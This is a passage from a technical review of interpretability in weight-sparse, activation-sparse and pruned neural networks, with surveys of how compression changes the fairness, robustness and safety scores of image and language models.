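2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. It therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative number favours a single one.

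Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 on the opening mark and 0 on nine other tokens. The head gives the opening mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the output is 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single mark.

This explanation treats the query as constant. Gao and colleagues tested that assumption by fixing the query at one value for all kinds of code. The model's loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss. They also checked whether the circuit's nodes had the same meaning in ordinary code as in the task, and found that only some did.

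The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Because there are so few edges, a researcher might be able to find this circuit by following them, without knowing the task in advance.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is a list inside a list. One attention head in the model's circuit gives nearly equal weight to all the tokens so far and averages a signal that is high on open brackets, rather than counting them. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold, and if it is, the model outputs `]]`.

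The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The table shows how this would work if the signal were 1 on each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold were 0.15.

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
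| Flat list after a comment with a stray open bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes from the circuit and then produced them in the complete, unpruned model. In long nested lists, the model closed one list when it should have closed two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so it does not come from sparse training. The sparse model also closed a flat list twice when a comment contained an open bracket.

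These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's accuracy because they concern inputs outside the original task and held in the complete model. But finding this circuit took more manual work. Gao and colleagues removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that this can hide superposition. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and other parts that the description leaves out have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

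They only partly understood the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type.

### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability, partly because modern chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its circuits for dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits, and scattered nonzero weights do not fit the blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and do not propose them as replacements for leading models. They also struggled to keep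 models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They hope instead to use sparse models to explain dense ones. For this, they train a sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers, and connect the two with bridges. A bridge is a pair of small converters, one of which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's while the other does the reverse. There is a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Training minimizes the sum of

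- the sparse model's ordinary loss in predicting code,
- the converters' errors,
- the divergence from the dense model's predictions when a run starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one, and
- the same divergence when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

The last two terms are meant to make each sparse layer do the same job as the corresponding dense layer, which matching only the final outputs would not ensure.

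In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models code with a string in double quotation marks. They worked out how the sparse model's channel for the type of mark would change if the mark were single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines such as `while True`, which need a colon, from lines such as `return True`. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

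The tests show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that control these two choices, but not that the dense model computes its answers in the same steps as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models only on narrow subjects such as deception, which would require fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

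Researchers find circuits in sparse models by searching for parts that give the right answers, which can be misleading, as the tests on BERT with random weights showed. In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiments on short stories in English and found several cases where the search was misleading. The replication also confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, this time counted in nodes. Their circuits were smaller than a dense model's on two of the three tasks, and the results on the third were mixed.

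One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" for men's names and "when" for women's, which make no sense in the sentences. Pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, though it had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning probably built the circuit from parts that do other things.

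Circuits for the sensible tasks also differed from the complete model. In one circuit, the attention head attended mainly to the name in the complete model, but equally to every word after pruning. The pruned head still worked because the search had kept only values that are near zero on every word except names. In another circuit, a node that was positive on men's names in the complete model became negative on women's names after pruning.

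The clearest test used sentences such as "When Mia was at the park, Leo called", where the next word should be "her". In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was a man's and the other a woman's. Two rules therefore give the right answer:

| Rule | "Mia … Leo called" | "Mia … Rita called" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the first name | her | her |
| Choose the opposite of the second name | her | him |

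The complete model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and almost always failed when both names had the same gender.

One cause may be layer normalization, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size. Suppose the complete model's activations have a size of 100 and push towards the right answer by 10. A circuit that pushes by only 1 can do better than the complete model if its activations have a size of only 5, because its push is then 20% of the total instead of 10%. Keeping the complete model's scale made the circuits much larger. They also generalized better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this does not fully solve the problem.

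The replication replaced deleted parts with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used their mean values. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that means might have been more faithful. With means, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would have had around 100 nodes. Because the methods differ, the results do not show that the circuits for Python code are wrong. The researcher blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself.

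Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, a circuit must behave the same when a supposedly irrelevant node takes its value from any other input, and values with the same supposed meaning must be interchangeable. They defended replacing nodes with their mean activations by arguing that unnatural activations should harm a circuit much more often than help it. That argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search over thousands of masks favors the rare combinations that help. The nonsense task shows that such a search can find them, at least when the removed nodes are set to zero.

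Researchers working on parameter decomposition have seen similar problems. They point out that a search can delete important parts whose effects cancel out. They suggest testing a circuit by deleting random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the parts outside it, since a real circuit should keep working whichever of them are missing. The bracket experiment avoids the problem differently, because the complete model made the mistakes predicted from the circuit.

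### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task or searching for a circuit. They ask whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters, in any text. Their method has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a large amount of text, and record where its predictions change most.
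2. Show these places to another language model, and have it write up to 100 short programs that describe what they have in common.
3. Score each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not.
4. Take the best rule and test it on ten other pieces of text.

The score uses two quantities, recovery and inverse. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns when the weight is active only where the rule applies, and inverse is the share that returns when the weight is active everywhere else.

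score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.00004 above normal, so recovery is 90%. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves the loss 0.00038 above normal, so the inverse is 5%. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.90) and one minus the inverse (0.95), which is 0.90. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would have full recovery without explaining anything.

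They tested one of the sparse models for Python code, a sparse and a dense model from the replication on short stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. A weight counts as robust only if its average score on the ten other texts was reliably high enough.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new text | Robust |
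|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Short stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Short stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match these results.)

The two models for short stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the robust share from 1.5% to 9.6%. The dense model would look more than half as interpretable as the sparse one if judged by the first column alone.

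One weight in the model for Python code mattered almost exclusively at the words "import" and "from". In a neuron that responds to numbers, different weights mattered for numbers with one, two and three digits. Most rules check for particular tokens, sometimes together with a neighbouring word.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Their figures may be too low, because the rules can't easily express conditions such as "inside an open string". Changing the language model that writes the rules also changed the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

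Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model were left without a robust rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most of a sparse model's weights have explanations, but this counts the zero weights as trivially interpretable. By that standard, setting 90% of any network's weights to zero would make it at least 90% interpretable.

### Fewer connections without simpler circuits

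Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, looked for circuits in image classifiers pruned after training, mainly the vision transformer DeiT-III. The pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Removing 70% of the weights and then fine-tuning lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 83.7% to 80.4%.

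The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported that the pruned network's circuits for recognizing single classes had about 2.5 times fewer edges, but about as many nodes or more. It found no consistent improvement in the neurons, the features that another network extracted from the activations, or the attribution maps.

A later version explains that if pruning removes 70% of all weights, a circuit that keeps the same nodes will lose roughly 70% of its edges too, which would account for the missing edges. The circuits contained 22.8% of the dense network's weights and 24.2% of the pruned network's remaining weights, so they shrank slightly less than the network as a whole. Their share of the network's nodes rose from 15.0% to 15.8%, and only 31 of 100 classes had smaller circuits.

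Zhang found these differences by keeping the scale of layer normalization fixed during the search, as in part of the replication on short stories. When the scale was not fixed, the pruned network's circuits could look smaller than the dense network's. The difference in size also depended on the order of the images. On 20 classes, the circuits of a network with 90% of its weights removed were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense network's when the images were sorted by class, but only 1.5 points larger when they were shuffled.

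The later version also separates the effects of pruning from those of the fine-tuning that follows it. On a score for how well neurons distinguish between classes, the original network got 0.853, the pruned and fine-tuned network got 0.791, and an unpruned network with the same fine-tuning got 0.773. The fine-tuning, rather than the pruning, therefore seems to have made the neurons less specific.

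A common test of an attribution map hides the pixels that the map ranks as most important and measures how quickly the network loses confidence. A faster loss normally counts as a sign of a better map. Pruned networks lost confidence faster than the dense network, but they did so even with random maps, so the faster loss was not evidence of better maps. The advantage of real maps over random ones fell from 0.18 in the dense network to 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90% removed.

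The circuits did identify weights that matter for their classes. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without fine-tuning, which lowered accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the weights in the dense network's alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the probability of the right class, whereas restoring the same number of weights from other circuits or at random reversed at most 42%.

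These results do not contradict the finding of smaller circuits in models trained with sparse weights. Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around the few connections available, while pruning removes connections after the computation is organized. This explanation still needs a direct test. The sparse language models had up to 99.9% of their weights at zero and worked on simple code, so they differ from the pruned vision transformer in sparsity, data and training method. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would show which of these differences matters.

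### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once but leaves the weights dense. Its main model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay active for each token. A neuron that is rarely active can specialize in one concept, even though it still has all its connections.

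To measure this, a language model described what activates a neuron and then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in 20 other examples. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 0.605 |
| Dense, equally wide | 0.667 |
| Sparse activations | 0.866 |

The comparison with the equally wide model shows that most of the improvement comes from sparsity and not from having more neurons.

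Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind single predictions. For a story in which a hungry character is looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for the word "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached this level, and the median size was 12. These circuits have the same weakness as those in the replication on short stories. The search finds a set of neurons that gives the right word when all others are set to zero, but a set that works for one sentence may not work for similar ones.

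Sparse activations seem to need less extra capacity than sparse weights. Across 35 models of different widths and sparsities, the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the rest of the model, and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. This formula comes from very small models, so it may not hold for large ones.

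Because the model's neurons are mostly interpretable, researchers can use them to check other tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer using sparse features, and a sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs the layer's output. The transcoder's features were closer to the real neurons, averaging a similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither recovered the neurons exactly, although both had the right number of features and the right number active at once.

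They also used distillation to study why ordinary neurons are hard to interpret. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192. Most of the activity linked to a sparse neuron went to about 20 neurons in the student, and each student neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One student neuron, for example, mixed signals related to parts of the body, verbs after "they", the word "again", and expressions of time.

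The student's weights were also fairly close to weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled ones. The theory of superposition predicts this when a network has to fit many concepts into few neurons. However, the student learned only to copy one layer, and a dense model trained on text may mix concepts differently.

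## What surveys of ordinary compressed models show

Surveys of networks compressed only to save memory or time rarely find benefits such as greater fairness or safety. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes little, but heavy pruning causes losses that don't show up in average accuracy. Some apparent gains in fairness and safety seem to come from the model becoming less capable.

### Losses that the average hides

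Suppose researchers test a classifier on 2,000 images, of which 100, or 5%, show an unusual group of people.

| | Right answers, unusual group | Right answers, everyone else | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 | 1,710 of 1,900 | 90% |
| Compressed | 70 of 100 | 1,710 of 1,900 | 89% |
| Compressed, with a small gain elsewhere | 70 of 100 | 1,729 of 1,900 | 89.95% |

A 20-point loss for the unusual group lowers the average by only 1 point. If everyone else gains 1 point, the average hardly moves.

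To look for such losses, Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers on ImageNet for each level of compression (*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, 2019). They either pruned the smallest weights gradually during training or rounded the weights afterwards. They tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes changed more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images on which the 30 compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of 30 uncompressed networks.

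| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 16-bit rounding | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit rounding (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The lowest counts are close to what chance would produce. A class counted as affected if its p-value was 0.05 or less, and about 50 of 1,000 classes would meet that threshold by chance. Rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network, so the 2,019 images in that row are probably borderline cases on which any two groups of 30 networks might disagree. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are far higher. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

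The images that pruning affected most were also hard for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, so part of the lost accuracy is only disagreement with bad labels. But 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab.

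### Which group loses depends on the measure

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested whether these losses fall on particular groups of people. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate of false positives (people wrongly classified as blond) rose by a relative 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. The table applies these increases, and those for other errors, to the original error rates.

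| Error | Men, before → after | Women, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly classified as blond | 0.9% → 1.4% | 4.1% → 4.4% |
| Blond but not recognized | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% → 3.0% | 7.2% → 8.9% |

The 49.5% relative rise is an increase of half a percentage point. Blond women lost more than blond men in both percentage points and relative terms, and the relative rise in all errors was almost the same for both sexes.

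Hooker and colleagues link the false positives to the scarcity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, while blond women make up 14%. This explanation doesn't fit well, because the false positives here are non-blond men labeled as blond, and the training set has many non-blond men. The network was already bad at recognizing blond men before pruning, which is better evidence of harm from their scarcity. Pruning did distribute new errors unevenly, though. The false positive rate for older men rose from 1.1% to 2.3%.

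Large effects on bias may require extreme pruning. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) gives a bias amplification score for several facial traits in the same set of photographs. The score for "big nose" was 1.9 without pruning, 2.9 at 90% sparsity and 8.6 at 99.5%. The score for blond hair fell from 1.0 to 0.4 over the same range.

### Blurred and noisy images

The 2019 study also tested pruned networks on images with natural corruption, such as blur, fog or grain. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on images with one kind of grain was, in relative terms, 40% lower than an unpruned network's. If the unpruned network classified half of those images correctly, the pruned one would classify 30% correctly. The smallest loss was 8%, for changes in brightness.

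*A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) found that the result depends on the pruning method. The study compared six methods on CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, using five network designs, five levels of sparsity from 50% to 95%, and five networks for each combination.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with an unpruned network |
|---|---|---|
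| Fine-tuning | Train, prune once, train a little more | Lower |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Prune in steps during training | Lower |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, return the remaining weights to early values, train again, and repeat | Moderately higher |
| Learning rate rewinding | The same, but keep the trained weights and restart only the learning rate schedule | Moderately higher |
| Edgepopup | Choose which weights to delete from a random network, and never train the rest | Clearly higher |
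| Biprop | Like edgepopup, but with binary weights | Clearly higher |

The losses with fine-tuning and gradual pruning were largest at high sparsity. Hooker and colleagues had used gradual magnitude pruning, which also did badly in this study, so the pruning method explains at least part of the disagreement between the two studies.

The networks produced by edgepopup and biprop were sometimes slightly less accurate on clean images, and they needed a large starting network to do well at high sparsity. Diffenderfer and colleagues also added wave patterns of different frequencies to the images. With 80% of the weights removed, edgepopup and biprop lowered the error rate by up to 50 percentage points at some frequencies, while fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by up to 10.

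Extra training may account for some of the gain from learning rate rewinding, because each round is a complete training run that builds on the previous one. It is less likely to explain the gain from weight rewinding, which discards most of what the weights learned in earlier rounds, and it can't explain the gain from edgepopup, which doesn't train the weights.

### Surveys of language models

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad survey of compressed language models. They tested LLaMA-2 13B, its chat version, and Vicuna 13B, another chat model. They quantized the models with GPTQ and AWQ, and pruned them with three methods, including Wanda and SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to reduce the damage. All the pruning followed a 2:4 pattern, which removes two of every four consecutive weights and lets the model run faster on some chips.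 The researchers scored the models from 0 to 100 on each of eight measures, which covered stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness.

When models were compressed to half their original size, quantization changed nearly every score by less than 3 points. The one large change was a 20-point gain on toxicity for Vicuna with GPTQ. Pruning moved many scores by 10 to 40 points, in both directions. Hong and colleagues also found that models generally kept their trustworthiness at 4 bits but scored much lower on several measures at 3 bits, even when their general knowledge score held up.

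The comparison includes ordinary models with 7 billion weights, which take up about as much memory as the compressed ones. Size affects the scores even without compression. The 7B version of LLaMA-2 Chat scored 9 points higher than the 13B version on adversarial text and 8 points lower on stereotypes. Without the 7B model, a reader might assume that any compressed model of that size would differ from the original in similar ways.

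*UniComp* gives a more recent picture and adds distillation. Its main tests use Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two models from 2024, and seven compression methods. Thirty datasets measure reliability, including these four aspects:

- **Safety:** resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), refusing misuse, and not refusing harmless requests.
- **Fairness:** recognizing and rejecting stereotypes, and not disparaging people or preferring one group.
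- **Robustness:** coping with noisy or unfamiliar text.
- **Privacy:** handling sensitive requests properly and not revealing private data.

The table gives each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original model's score, first for Llama and then for Qwen. The reasoning column covers mathematics and science questions.

| Method | Reasoning | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
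| Wanda, 50% pruned | 40 / 79 | 101 / 77 | 85 / 58 | 84 / 97 | 95 / 108 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 48 / 76 | 101 / 78 | 71 / 67 | 93 / 96 | 82 / 105 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 87 / 95 | 98 / 93 | 68 / 103 | 99 / 102 | 96 / 102 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 81 / 99 | 84 / 87 | 77 / 72 | 97 / 103 | 92 / 94 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 88 / 97 | 102 / 96 | 70 / 67 | 98 / 104 | 88 / 103 |
| Distillation (Minitron-Width / Low-Rank Clone) | 61 / 57 | 84 / 72 | 75 / 124 | 79 / 102 | 70 / 95 |

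No method improved safety by more than 2%, and most fairness scores fell. With Wanda, Llama lost 60% of its reasoning score but kept its safety score, while Qwen kept much more of its reasoning score and lost almost a quarter of its safety score. Across all 17 combinations of model and method, retained general performance correlated strongly with robustness (0.86) and almost not at all with safety (−0.04). Its correlations with fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant either, but with 17 combinations a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate link is still possible.

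A model can score 100 even if its behavior has changed, because each score is an average of ratios. Suppose a model's resistance to jailbreaks falls from 80% to 60%, its refusal of misuse stays at 90%, and its willingness to answer harmless requests rises from 40% to 50%. The three ratios are 75, 100 and 125, so the safety score is 100, although the model is much easier to jailbreak.

### When a weaker model looks fairer

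A model can score well on some tests because it is unable to answer. In their survey, Hong and colleagues count any response outside the expected set of answers as a refusal. They treat refusals as safe in the privacy test, as negative predictions in the fairness test, and as errors in the adversarial robustness test. If the fairness test asks which men and women have high incomes, a model that produces only gibberish is counted as predicting a low income for everyone, and therefore as treating men and women equally. Hong and colleagues mark results where the refusal rate changed by more than 10%, so readers can see where this may have happened.

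In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (small language models), Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pruning Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda in a 2:4 pattern doubled its fairness score but lowered its other scores.

| Model | Fairness | Ethics | Robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 81% | 72% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | 72% | 60% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, not compressed | 43% | 83% | 66% | 60% |
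| Llama-3.2-1B, not compressed | 71% | 74% | 59% | 60% |

The smallest uncompressed model scores about as high on this fairness test as the pruned one. High scores may therefore be common among weaker models, pruned or not. But the same pruning lowered Gemma-1.1-7B's fairness score from 45% to 36%.

Lin and colleagues average the four scores into one measure of trustworthiness, which makes the problem worse. By that average, Wanda did better than SparseGPT on Llama with the 2:4 pattern (55.3% against 53.8%), although it scored lower on ethics, privacy and robustness. In their quantization tests, rounding to 4 bits changed the average by less than 4 points in most of the models, and two Qwen models lost less than 2 points even at 3 bits. Hong and colleagues found worse results at 3 bits, but they used different models and tests.

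### Are distilled language models less toxic?

Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, reported that distillation made GPT-2 less toxic and possibly less biased. They distilled the 12-layer model into students with 4 to 10 layers, had each model complete thousands of sentences, and used a classifier to count the toxic completions. The students produced fewer than GPT-2, and the smallest students produced the fewest. Gender bias was also lower in smaller models on one test, but a broader test of stereotypes showed no clear change.

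The students also wrote less. On one set of prompts, their texts averaged 110 to 113 units, compared with 199 for GPT-2. Even if every unit had the same 0.05% chance of being toxic, 9.5% of GPT-2's texts would contain something toxic, but only 5.5% of the students' would. Length does not explain the differences between the students, because the smallest wrote slightly more than the others and was still the least toxic.

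Poorer language modeling could explain those differences. Xu and Hu trained the students on about 1% of GPT-2's training data, and the smaller students were worse at predicting text. They acknowledge this problem, which also affects the test of gender bias. In that test, a model chooses between two sentences that differ only in a pronoun. A model choosing at random would pick the anti-stereotypical sentence half the time, so a biased model can look fairer by becoming less certain.

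Xu and Hu tested whether size alone was responsible by comparing three sizes of DialoGPT, a family of dialogue models trained without distillation. The smaller ones were not less toxic. This is some evidence that small size doesn't always reduce toxicity, but DialoGPT was also trained differently from the GPT-2 students. A better control would be a model of the same size as the students, trained on the same sample of text without the teacher's probabilities.

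Later results are mixed. In *UniComp*, the two distilled versions of Llama kept 69% and 75% of the original's fairness score. The distilled version of Qwen reached 124% of its original's score, but lost more safety than any other compressed version of Qwen. These tests measure a different aspect of fairness than toxicity in free text, so they don't directly refute the 2022 result.

Lin and colleagues control for size by comparing an ordinary Qwen2.5-3B with a copy further trained to imitate Qwen2.5-7B. The distilled copy scored 1 to 2.5 points higher on all four measures. They attribute the gain to a more reliable teacher, but the teacher scored lower than the student on robustness and fairness. On fairness, the teacher scored 28%, while the student scored 30% before distillation and 32% after it. For at least these two measures, the gain can't come simply from copying a better model. It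 may come from the extra training text, but testing this would require a third 3B model trained on that text without a teacher.

### Does pruning make models refuse more?

Moderate pruning may help some chat models resist jailbreaks. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned 10% to 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three chat models without retraining them. They tested the models on 225 harmful requests combined with ten existing jailbreak prompts. LLaMA-2 Chat refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, with an average increase of 8.5%, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all.

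Hasan and colleagues tried to rule out a loss of ability as the reason pruned models resisted jailbreaks. They counted a failed attempt at the harmful task as a successful jailbreak, so a model could not score better by giving bad instructions. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat's score on general knowledge fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that pruning shifted the model's attention toward the harmful request and away from the story around it. However, their standard benchmarks do not measure whether the pruned model also refuses more harmless requests.

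The result was weaker on other tests. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the original model already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the model with 20% sparsity refused 5,706. Hasan and colleagues also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request, on each version of the model. It succeeded on 4 of 10 requests at 0%, 20% and 40% sparsity, on 5 at 10%, and on none at 30%. They report a significant improvement at 30% (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.09. Testing four levels of pruning also made one good result by chance more likely.

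Other studies that pruned more heavily don't generally support the idea. In the survey by Hong and colleagues, LLaMA-2 13B Chat did 32 points worse on toxicity after 2:4 pruning with Wanda. In *UniComp*, 50% pruning with Wanda left Llama's safety score about the same and lowered Qwen's by 23%. Both studies removed more weights than Hasan and colleagues did, so light pruning could still slightly help models that already refuse most harmful requests.

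### The text used for calibration

Many compression methods run the model on a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide which weights to remove or how to round them. *UniComp* reports that using mathematics and science problems as calibration data, instead of ordinary web text, raised a pruned Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 37% to 55%, with the same share of weights removed. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models.

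The choice of calibration text may also help explain why surveys disagree about fairness. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B's fairness score doubled in tests by Lin and colleagues but fell to 94% of its original value in *UniComp*. Lin and colleagues calibrated with text from Wikipedia, whereas *UniComp* used web text. The two studies also combine their fairness tests differently, which could also contribute to the disagreement.

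Hong and colleagues repeated their 50% SparseGPT experiments with three random samples of web text as calibration data and reported the average. Averaging makes the results depend less on any one sample, but they could still depend on the kind of text. *UniComp* varied the kind of text but measured the effect only on reasoning and knowledge, so it doesn't show whether better calibration data would also preserve safety or fairness.
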